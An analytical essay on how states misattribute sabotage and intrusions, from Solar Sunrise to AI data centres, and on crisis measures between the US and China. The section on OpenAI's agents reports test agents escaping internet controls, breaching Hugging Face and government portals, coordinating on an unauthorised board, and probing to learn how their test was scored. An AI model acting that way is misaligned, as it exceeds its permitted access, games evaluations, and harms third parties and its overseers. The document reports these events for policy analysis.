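Solar Sunrise was the American code name for the intrusions into US military networks in February 1998 that investigators at first blamed on Iraq. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2023) show why the suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had closed three sites to weapons inspectors in January, and by 6 February the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. The intruders got into at least 11 military systems, and investigators traced them to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of Iraq's few gateways to the internet. None of the systems was classified, but they held logistics records the military needed to deploy its forces, so Iraq had an obvious reason to attack them. Officials had also taken part in an exercise about a foreign attack on their networks less than a year earlier.

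These clues were weaker than they looked. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said people had been trying to get into the Pentagon's computers every day for years, so some intrusion would have coincided with almost any deployment. The route through the Emirates showed only that the intruders had used a computer there.

Accounts differ on how firmly officials blamed Iraq. The Register reports that Hamre and others became convinced they were watching a sophisticated Iraqi attack. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes Hamre as saying that after about a week they thought it was "probably hackers" but could not be sure because of the overseas connection. Both accounts may be true if they describe different weeks. Hamre was also speaking after the case had been solved, when he had reason to present himself as cautious.

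Investigators took three weeks to find the intruders. They gathered computer records from Harvard and from a member of the public whose machine the intruders had used, and obtained a court order to intercept data. On 25 February they searched the homes of two teenagers in California, who confessed in front of their parents. An older teenager in Israel had guided them. The next morning the Daily Mail's *Britons Hack into Pentagon* (1998) reported that the hackers were British.

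Officials helped prevent a wrong response by not claiming more than they knew. They told reporters they had no evidence that the intruders wanted to disrupt the deployment (Democracy Now!, *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems*, 1998). Luck also helped, because on 23 February, two days before the searches in California, UN secretary-general Kofi Annan reached an agreement with Iraq that postponed the threatened bombing. If bombing had begun the week before, the United States would have been at war with Iraq while still unsure whether Iraq was inside its networks.

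### A water pump in Illinois, 2011

In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A technician checked the computer logs and found that someone had connected from Russia five months earlier, using the account of a contractor who had helped set up the control system. Two days after the pump failed, a state intelligence centre reported that hackers in Russia had stolen the contractor's password and destroyed the pump by switching it on and off. The report leaked, and the press described the incident as possibly the first destructive foreign cyberattack on an American utility.

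The contractor had made the connection himself while on holiday in Russia, because the district had asked him to look at some data. His name was in the log, but nobody at the state centre had called him. Federal investigators did talk to him, and on 22 November the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion. A Senate subcommittee later found that the department's intelligence office had already passed the false story to other agencies.

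Investigators who search far enough back will often find something odd. Suppose a utility's records have a 10% chance of containing an innocent login from abroad in any given month. A search of five months of records then has a 41% chance of finding at least one. A foreign login in the same hour as the failure would have been much stronger evidence than one from the previous June.

The false report stood for twelve days but did little harm, because nobody was going to retaliate against Russia over a single pump. AI data centres also depend on pumps and on contractors who travel. If the cooling failed at a frontier training site during a crisis over Taiwan, and the logs contained an old login from Shanghai, officials could make the same mistake with much less time to correct it.

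### The Daejeon data centre fire, 2025

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs much of the South Korean government's computing. Firefighters needed about 22 hours to put it out, and more than 700 government systems went offline. The fire also destroyed a storage system that held many officials' work files and had no backup. South Korea is technically still at war with North Korea, whose hackers have attacked it for years, so it would have been natural to suspect sabotage.

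Officials do not appear to have seriously suspected sabotage. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries when one caught fire, so there were witnesses, and officials pointed to the batteries from the start. The police investigated negligence and concluded in November that the workers had not fully cut the power. South Korea's intelligence service did raise the national cyber alert level within days, but it was worried that hackers would exploit the confusion. Online rumours linked the fire to China, whose tour groups were about to gain visa-free entry.

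A more suspicious government would have had some reason to suspect sabotage. In October the intelligence service confirmed that hackers had been getting into the government's internal document system for almost three years, until that July. If the battery had caught fire in an empty room at night, investigators would have had a ruined data centre, a recent intrusion by hackers they could not firmly identify, and no witnesses. In a crisis, they might well have linked the intrusion to the fire.

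### The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks with little human direction, and their safeguards had been reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

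The intrusion was over by 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. It made this public the next day.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent review found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly. People had initially assumed that one or two were involved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised.

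The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July it looked as if they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises for the investigation.

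OpenAI could have known earlier, because the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. Some employees knew about the message board but apparently did not tell the executives responsible for security. The tests were also running without the safeguards used on OpenAI's public products, which would have flagged the incident as unsafe, according to the company's technical report.

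The public account kept changing for weeks. OpenAI later reported that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and clarified that some other incidents were unrelated. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure as long as each correction is dated. That is fair for a company explaining itself to customers, but a foreign government that suspected an attack might take each new version as a sign that the previous one was a lie.

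A wrong response was unlikely because the victim and the company responsible were both American, both could call in the same outside investigators, and neither had armed forces. But the timing could have raised suspicion of China. CSIS mentions the Hugging Face incident alongside a speech in which Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. On 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly took responsibility, CSIS was running its Red Kraken exercise, with members of Congress on the American side.

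### Agents in government systems

OpenAI's agents also reached government systems. On 18 June 2026, one of them reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. If Australian officials had noticed the agent in June and asked OpenAI about it, the company would not have known about the incident.

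The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

The Australian and American governments had little reason to treat any of this as hostile. Australia is an American ally, and Washington could demand an explanation from a company subject to US law. These relationships probably did more to keep the incidents small than the speed of the disclosures, which was poor in Australia's case.

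### If the target had been a rival

No AI agent is publicly known to have entered the systems of a Chinese laboratory or ministry without authorisation, so we can only infer what would follow. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory instead of Hugging Face, and Chinese investigators had traced them to OpenAI by 16 July. In the actual case, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July. Washington would therefore have spent four days sincerely denying responsibility, with no other explanation to offer. With a delay like the one in the Medicare case, this could have lasted for weeks.

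Better tracing would not have helped here. Iraq was cleared in 1998 because tracing showed that the intruders were somewhere else. In this case, tracing would have led correctly to a leading American AI company that also works for the US government, and only the conclusion about intent would have been wrong. Coordinated work by hundreds of agents would also have looked like a state operation, because no ordinary hacking group could put 700 people on one target.

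The evidence that could have corrected this was on OpenAI's computers. METR's researchers, whom OpenAI was willing to let in, needed six days inside the company to form a view. To convince Beijing, OpenAI might have had to show a rival government the records of its most advanced unreleased model, and Chinese officials would have had good reason to suspect that the company had edited those records first.

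Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, examine whether the United States or China might respond with force if it discovered the other's hackers in its networks during a crisis. They see a risk of this because spying looks so much like preparing to attack. But they acknowledge that earlier studies, using historical data, surveys and simulations, found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. Most cyberattacks do too little damage to make a crisis worse, and they may even help to calm one because they are secret and bloodless.

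On that evidence, a war over an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face seems very unlikely. China would more probably have protested, cancelled talks or hacked an American laboratory in return. The danger would be greater if the agents had broken something, or if the two countries were already close to war. American officials could face the same problem with Chinese agents, since Chinese companies may know no more about what their agents are doing than OpenAI did.

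These incidents also give governments a new excuse. A state that deliberately broke into a rival's training site could blame an escaped agent, and after 2026 that claim would be easier to believe. This would weaken deterrence by making it easier for attackers to avoid punishment, but it might also help end a crisis. A victim that suspected the truth but did not want a fight could publicly accept the excuse, much as Washington kept quiet about Soviet pilots in the Korean War.

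### A think tank's report, read as a threat

States also judge each other by what their experts say. One example is *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. CNAS, a Washington think tank, released it on 27 August 2026. The report discusses how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China, without predicting whether AGI will arrive.

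Much of the report would discourage an attack. It says building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. It also says AGI does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. In the decision rule for preventive attack, both points lower the probability that a rival's project would prove decisive. The report's nine recommendations include discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels.

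Two other, more hostile recommendations are that Washington should hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. The executive summary does not mention strikes on data centres, but the body of the report does. TechRadar quotes a passage that discusses sabotage by infiltrators or cyberattack, then describes missiles and bombs as the "final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to escalation. According to the South China Morning Post, the report says the government should consider strikes, including preventive ones, and weigh the risk of general war. The report therefore treats an attack on Chinese data centres as an option worth examining but does not recommend one, a distinction that may not reassure Chinese readers much.

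Discussing the report at an online event on Thursday 3 September, Stokes said that agencies including the Pentagon should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared the task to the way earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and then "work[ed] backwards from the science to the policy implications."

By 7:41 the next morning in Beijing, still Thursday evening in Washington, Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, had published an article under a headline saying that an American think tank had proposed to attack Chinese data centres. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism". An AI-generated entry in a database run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, also used the word "proposes" in its title, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. (The OECD warns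 that these entries do not represent its views.)

| Source | What it says about the idea |
|---|---|
| CNAS, executive summary | Hold an exercise on when and how to intervene against Chinese AGI |
| CNAS, passage that TechRadar quotes | Kinetic attacks are the last and most dangerous option |
| TechRadar, headline | "Bomb Chinese data centers" |
| Guancha, headline | A think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres |
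| Global Times | The report openly discusses strikes, and the idea could become official policy |
| OECD database, title | A think tank proposes military strikes |

Global Times based its case on the people involved, pointing out that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official on Asia, had helped to found CNAS, that the think tank has long advised the government, and that Stokes had worked in the White House. It took Stokes's remark about working backwards as an admission that the report was meant to influence policy from the start. It even treated the relative silence of the American press as a sign of indulgence, and held that against Washington.

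Some of this is reasonable, since think tanks like CNAS do supply administrations with staff and ideas, and Stokes was asking government agencies to act. But Global Times said only that these ideas might become policy later, and offered no evidence that any official had adopted them. The remark about working backwards also sounds more sinister without the comparison to nuclear weapons. Because Global Times has reasons to portray Washington as reckless, its article is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believed.

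A report like this should change a careful reader's estimate only slightly, because American think tanks study many wars that no government intends to fight. If a Chinese analyst sees a 5% chance that Washington is seriously considering strikes, and thinks the report is 1.5 times as likely to appear in that case as otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 7%. But the news stories all come from the same report and event, and several of them rely on the South China Morning Post. An analyst who treated five such stories as independent, equally strong evidence would arrive at about 29%.

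It took three weeks to learn the truth in Solar Sunrise, whereas CNAS's summary and recommendations were public from the first day. The stronger version spread anyway. It did no visible diplomatic damage, since Trump and Xi still met later in September and discussed AI, and they had more important business to settle than one think tank's report.

Such talk of bombing data centres could matter more if it is repeated often enough. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, says that the idea has already spread from military journals and Silicon Valley to "capitals around the world", and calls it irresponsible. TechRadar asks whether the same logic would justify China in bombing American data centres. Chinese planners could ask that too. If they concluded that Washington was preparing to strike, the kind of spiral Jervis described could begin.

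### Near misses that stay secret

All of these cases were made public, but governments have good reason to hide the worst ones. Suppose governments wrongly suspect a rival 50 times and come close to using force in five of those cases. If the public hears about 40% of the 45 harmless cases but only 10% of the near misses, it will know of 18 harmless cases and, on average, half a near miss. Near misses would then appear to be about 3% of all cases instead of 10%.

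The bias can also go in the opposite direction. False alarms that are quickly traced to something minor, such as a blown fuse, rarely get written up, so the typical false alarm may be even less eventful than the published ones.

Even famous cases are poorly documented. *SOLAR SUNRISE After 25 Years* (2026) reports that the National Security Archive searched official websites for Solar Sunrise and found only a couple of dozen items that mention it. One of them, a 99-page report from the attorney general written a year after the intrusions, mentions them only in a single footnote. As with the nuclear cases, countries that open their archives are also overrepresented in the record. If Chinese officials have ever blamed Washington for a fire that turned out to be an accident, outsiders would probably not know.

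The record of incidents involving AI agents depends largely on what developers notice and choose to disclose. OpenAI did not discover until August where one of its agents had been in June. It may have missed other visits, and developers who publish less may have found visits by their own agents without disclosing them.

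## Measures to keep a limited attack from spreading

A phone call to the contractor would have settled the Illinois water pump case within a day. Rival states can rarely clear up a mistake so easily, because they have to set up a hotline in advance, decide who will answer it, and have reason to believe each other. Governments have also tried promising to leave certain targets alone, announcing how they would respond to an attack, and letting foreign inspectors in. Most experience with these measures comes from pairs of states.

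### Hotlines and rules for close encounters

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and by the end Moscow was broadcasting its replies on the radio to save time. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. The hotline was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone. Each side typed in its own language, so nobody had to interpret an angry leader on the spot.

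The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, in what Israel said was a mistake, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, which Soviet officers could check against what the aircraft did next. But a hotline can also increase tensions. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing in Syria.

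A government accused of sabotage has a harder task than Johnson did. In the earlier example of a training site that fails during a crisis, the victim was 67% sure that its rival was responsible, even after the rival denied it. Suppose the rival also offers to open its records to investigators, and that 60% of innocent rivals would do this but only 20% of guilty ones. The chance of sabotage then falls to 40%. A fast line therefore helps most when a government can use it to send something that a guilty government would be reluctant to send.

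The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 aimed to prevent accidents between American and Soviet forces that met every day. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and some had collided. The agreement required ships that followed each other to keep a safe distance, without specifying one, and banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. Captains used agreed signals to explain their movements, and the two navies met every year to go through complaints in private. Serious incidents became less common, and the agreement survived the Middle East war of 1973, when both fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. But it could not settle legal disagreements. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about a right of passage.

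A similar agreement for AI agents might require each agent to identify its owner, list the kinds of system agents must stay out of, and set up a yearly meeting of the engineers who handle complaints. This would suit agents that stray by accident, as OpenAI's did. It would do little about spies, because hackers try to stay hidden, whereas naval crews could see each other.

Rules of conduct are fairly easy to extend to more parties. The Soviet Union later signed naval agreements with Britain and other NATO members, and in 2014 more than 20 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. Any number of navies can use the same set of signals, whereas five states would need ten hotlines to connect every pair.

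### The uneven record of US–China lines

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008, but contact has often failed when it was needed.

| Date | Event | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collide, and the Chinese pilot dies | Chinese officials do not take the American ambassador's calls for hours |
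| October 2020 and January 2021 | American intelligence suggests that Chinese leaders fear an American attack | General Mark Milley calls his Chinese counterpart to reassure him |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | China cancels several sets of military talks |
| February 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China declines a call from the American defence secretary |
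| November 2023 | Presidents Biden and Xi meet in California | They agree to restore military contacts |

US officials tend to see contact as most valuable when relations are worst, while China has repeatedly cut it off to show displeasure. The Soviet Union had the same problem during the border clashes of March 1969, when Premier Kosygin tried to phone the Chinese leadership and the operator refused to connect him.

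Milley's calls are the best evidence that these lines can correct a misreading. They worked between two senior officers who had dealt with each other before, at a time when China was willing to answer. At their summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

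### The AI-incident channel

The White House announced a separate line for AI on 25 September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the line will be between the US and China, with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits alongside it. The American text refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a slight difference in the timing of the next exchange, which the American version sets for "by November 2026" and the Chinese version for "in November 2026".

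It is unclear whether that exchange took place, as no news report appears to have confirmed it by 4 December. The first one was held in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that officials would return to the subject in Shenzhen in about two months, ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the officials' dialogue, and Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which Caixin published on 24 November, still described it as upcoming.

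Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control. Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, a human could still order an attack on a data centre.

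The channel may not be open yet either. The September announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

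Specialists have different incidents in mind for the planned US-China AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo expects the trigger to be an AI agent that gets into systems without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do great economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. According to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese side hopes the November AI talks will lead to a common scale of risks, reporting deadlines, a list of what to share, and consequences for a government that fails to report.

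All of these proposals deal mainly with harm that AI causes. A fire at a training site is a different sort of event, and neither government has said whether the other could use the channel to ask about one. Adding such fires to the list would take little effort. It is awkward to ask a government in public whether it was responsible, and a private channel that both sides already use for technical matters would be a natural place to ask.

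A government can report only the incidents it knows about. Triolo says both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home. Those reports could still come late, since OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice what its own agent had done in the Medicare case. The other government must also believe what it is told. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche considers the channel a step in the right direction but sees no clear way for either government to assure the other that an agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Opening company records would help, but Triolo warns that the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

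Politics may decide the matter before these details do. Since mid-November, Washington has tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI chips and warned American firms about doing business in China, a warning Beijing called smearing, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi still expect to meet in Miami in December. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

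A bilateral channel also excludes other countries. If hackers from a third state sabotaged a Chinese training site, Washington could use the channel to deny involvement but probably could not say who was responsible. A government that hosts American data centres, such as the UAE's, would learn about the conversation only if Washington or Beijing told it. Wallstreetcn's account mentions bringing more countries into the discussion. The institute that published Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) runs a project called CATALINK, which aims to build a resilient global system for crisis messages. Two members of such a network could still exchange messages privately.

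### Promises not to attack

A state that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. India and Pakistan had each considered raiding the other's nuclear plants in the 1980s, and they tried to remove that fear with an agreement signed on 31 December 1988. Each promised not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action, direct or indirect, aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. This wording covers attacks through proxies and seems broad enough to cover cyber sabotage. The agreement applies to reactors, to plants that make, enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel, and to stores of radioactive material. On 1 January each year, the two governments exchange lists of these sites with their latitude and longitude.

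India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites since 1992, and continued to do so through the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site. During the 2025 fighting, rumours spread that India had bombed a suspected Pakistani nuclear store at Kirana Hills, but a senior Indian air force officer publicly denied it.

The agreement may deserve only part of the credit for this restraint, since India and Pakistan both openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and wind could carry fallout from a wrecked reactor back over the attacker's own territory. The agreement also has no inspections, and each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Still, exchanging the lists is a small act of cooperation that both governments have chosen to repeat even when relations were bad.

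Lists of AI facilities would establish which sites the promise covers. A rival would learn little from the coordinates, because satellite images and building permits already reveal where most of the large sites are. The mixed use of data centres, however, makes it difficult to settle which sites are covered.

| Sites the promise covers | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Every large data centre | Outsiders can check what belongs on the list | It would protect computers that direct military operations |
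| Sites that do no military work | It would protect civilian services | An owner could move military work in without anyone noticing |
| Every large data centre, in peacetime only | It needs no judgement about use | It would lapse just as a war began to spread |

The peacetime version looks the most practical. It addresses an attack by one great power on another that it is not already fighting, which is the case the 2026 strikes left open.

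But a state that fears a rival's bid for superintelligence may not want to give up the option of stopping it. India and Pakistan gave up little when they promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear plants, because both had already gone far enough towards a bomb that a raid on a few plants could no longer reliably prevent one. MAIM, by contrast, depends on rivals remaining able and willing to sabotage each other's AI projects. Washington and Beijing have little reason to attack sites that only serve users in peacetime, so they could agree to spare those more easily than the training sites they worry about.

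A promise also binds only the states that make it. In 2019 the operator of India's Kudankulam nuclear plant confirmed that it had found malware on its administrative network. Researchers linked the malware to hackers from North Korea, which had made no promise to India. Ownership would further complicate an AI agreement, because an American company's campus in the Gulf is on another state's soil. China might be willing to spare sites in the United States but still consider that campus a fair target, and Iran would not be party to the agreement.

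### Declared ladders and declared responses

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make clear in advance a ladder of hostile acts, from espionage up to attacks on many data centres at once and threats to assets unrelated to AI. Such a ladder can prevent misunderstanding only if rivals accept the same order. The paper puts the theft of a model on the same rung as covert sabotage, but an intelligence service might consider the theft ordinary espionage, and a company that had spent billions on the model might think it worse than a week without power. Talks about these differences could be more useful than the finished ladder, since each government would learn which acts the other takes most seriously.

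A state can also announce its own responses without waiting for an agreement. In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a group of more than 20 leaders and experts ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI assets first in importance. This is the opinion of a small group, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security. Their disclosed conflicts of interest mostly concern the recommendations on testing, auditing and standards, which would bring those companies business more directly than a deterrence strategy would.

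One American attempt at such a declaration had unclear results. In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors, including information technology, that he said should be off-limits to attack. Within three weeks Russian-speaking criminals had attacked hundreds of businesses through the software company Kaseya. This is poor evidence that the list failed, because the Russian government may not have been involved. Some critics objected at the time that the list implied that attacks on anything not on it were permitted.

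The objection applies to any precise line. Suppose an attacker gains 1 for every 10 megawatts of computing it disables, and the victim has announced that it will impose a loss of 20 on anyone who disables more than 100 megawatts. The attacker can disable exactly 100, gain 10 and suffer no loss. Now suppose the victim leaves the line vague, and the chance of retaliation rises by one percentage point for each megawatt disabled. The expected loss from any attack of up to 100 megawatts is then twice the gain, so none is worthwhile.

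Vagueness also creates a risk that a rival may cross the line without knowing it. A government could reduce that risk by stating clearly that it will respond to any deliberate damage, without specifying how strongly. Public declarations are also useful when there are several rivals, because they reach all of them, including a state nobody had thought of as an attacker.

### Remote sites and agreed vulnerability

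During the Cold War the superpowers put many of their missile silos far from large cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends the same for large AI data centres, so that an attack would not endanger a city. This limits the harm from an attack, whoever carries it out, and should also reduce the pressure to retaliate, since in several of the survey experiments deaths increased public demand for retaliation. The advice suits training sites better than sites that need to be near their users.

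Remote siting might, however, make an attack more likely by making retaliation less likely. In the worked example of the decision to attack, the victim retaliates with probability 0.3, and the attacker strikes if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the rival's project will bring dominance. If an empty desert site lowered the probability of retaliation to 0.2, that threshold would fall to 20%. A government that chose such a site would therefore be accepting a somewhat likelier attack in order to make it less deadly. That still seems worthwhile if the alternative is a gigawatt campus in the suburbs, because the deaths are what could turn the dispute into a war.

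The paper also favours formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Fortification is a reasonable concern, since strong defences against covert sabotage may leave a determined rival with no option but missiles. But the United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from missiles that other states, such as North Korea and Iran, might acquire. An understanding between Washington and Beijing to leave their data centres exposed would have the same weakness, because it would also make them vulnerable to cheap drones and ordinary criminals. The two governments could perhaps allow air defences that stop drones but forbid deep bunkers, which would take years to build and which satellites would probably spot.

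### Inspection and visible restraint

Inspection addresses the false positives Arnold describes, such as the sabotage of an ordinary cloud service. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives rivals leverage to demand inspections. It cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which the United States, Russia and more than 30 other countries let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. Members shared the images, which also benefited small countries without their own satellites. The United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

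Aircraft can't detect what a chip is calculating, and Arnold's doubts about judging AI progress from buildings and power lines also apply to inspectors who have to stay outside. The paper therefore suggests that an AI system could examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a new destabilising model, which would keep trade secrets from foreigners. The paper calls this idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the system and whoever built it.

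A fairly accurate inspector could still produce many false alarms. Suppose two out of 100 sites are dangerous, and the inspector classifies each site correctly 95% of the time. On average, it will flag 1.9 of the dangerous sites and 4.9 of the harmless ones, so about 72% of its warnings will be wrong. If it clears a site, the chance that the site is dangerous falls from 2% to about 0.1%. Inspection is therefore much better at reassuring a rival than at justifying an attack, and an agreement should require a second check before anyone acts on a warning.

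Sharing information about AI sites can also help an attacker. A state that knows which of its rival's sites is doing the most advanced training knows where to strike, and a visiting inspector may learn how the site is laid out. A report that gives only a verdict reveals less about the layout, but the rival would still know which site to strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions another option, an off-switch that several states could use jointly. It would let them halt a project without damaging anything, if the project's owner could be persuaded to install one.

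*Demonstrating Restraint* is about voluntary steps that a state can take, and its rivals can verify, to ease their fear of its lead in AI. The Soviet Union tried something similar with nuclear testing. It stopped its tests in August 1985, and the next year it let American scientists from a private organisation install seismic instruments near its main test site so that outsiders could check this. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, but the episode showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitoring on its own soil, which many Americans had doubted.

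An AI developer's government could try to reassure rivals by inviting foreign researchers to confirm that the company was not letting AI systems run its research unsupervised. The offer would mean little if the company was doing so at a second site. If there are several rivals, restraint by the leader that reassures China might also let the competitor in third place catch up.

### Investigators whom both sides believe

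An outside investigation gives an accused state a way to clear itself and the victim's leaders a reason to wait before retaliating. In March 2010 the South Korean warship Cheonan sank, killing 46 sailors. South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and after almost two months they concluded that a North Korean torpedo had hit the ship. South Korea responded with trade restrictions rather than force. But such an investigation may not persuade the accused state's allies, and China never accepted the finding. North Korea shelled a South Korean island eight months after the sinking.

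The Nord Stream explosions of September 2022 resemble sabotage of an AI facility because they destroyed expensive infrastructure, killed nobody and left several plausible culprits. Many people in the West at first suspected Russia, while Russia blamed the United States and Britain. Sweden, Denmark and Germany investigated separately. Sweden and Denmark closed their inquiries in 2024 without publicly naming a culprit, and German prosecutors pursued Ukrainian suspects. If a government had retaliated in the first week, it could well have hit the wrong state.

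In 2017 RAND researchers proposed a permanent international body of independent experts to attribute cyberattacks, which would exclude governments from membership. The speed of an investigation at an AI facility would depend mainly on access to company computers, which hold much of the evidence. Developers could agree in advance to admit named investigators within a day or two. But this would expose their most valuable secrets to outsiders, and a rival government would want someone it trusted to take part.

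Neutral investigation is one measure that may work better with more parties, because a group larger than two hostile powers usually includes some governments that both can tolerate. Singapore or Switzerland, for example, might supply investigators for a dispute between the United States and China. The investigators would have to identify attackers as well as detect attacks, since Baliga and colleagues found that detecting more attacks without tracing them can weaken deterrence.

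### Spare capacity

Leaders are more likely to wait for investigators' findings if the damage does not need an urgent response. A developer with four equal sites whose largest job needs three can lose any one of them and continue that job, provided it has kept recent copies of its work elsewhere. The fourth site can normally run jobs that the developer can pause, such as research experiments or services for customers who pay less for a weaker guarantee of availability. The fibre links between the sites would have to be fast enough for the largest job, which is hard to achieve at the frontier.

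The backup site also has to be somewhere the attacker cannot easily reach. Amazon's losses in the Gulf show the danger of placing sites that back each other up within range of the same enemy. Choosing a location is harder when there are several rivals. A backup site in Finland would be out of range of Iranian drones but close to Russia, and one in Japan would be near China and North Korea.

Rivals may not welcome such a reserve, since it makes the project harder to stop. An attacker would have to disable two of the four sites at about the same time to halt the largest job. That might deter a cautious government from attacking, but one that went ahead would have to start with an attack that looked much less limited.
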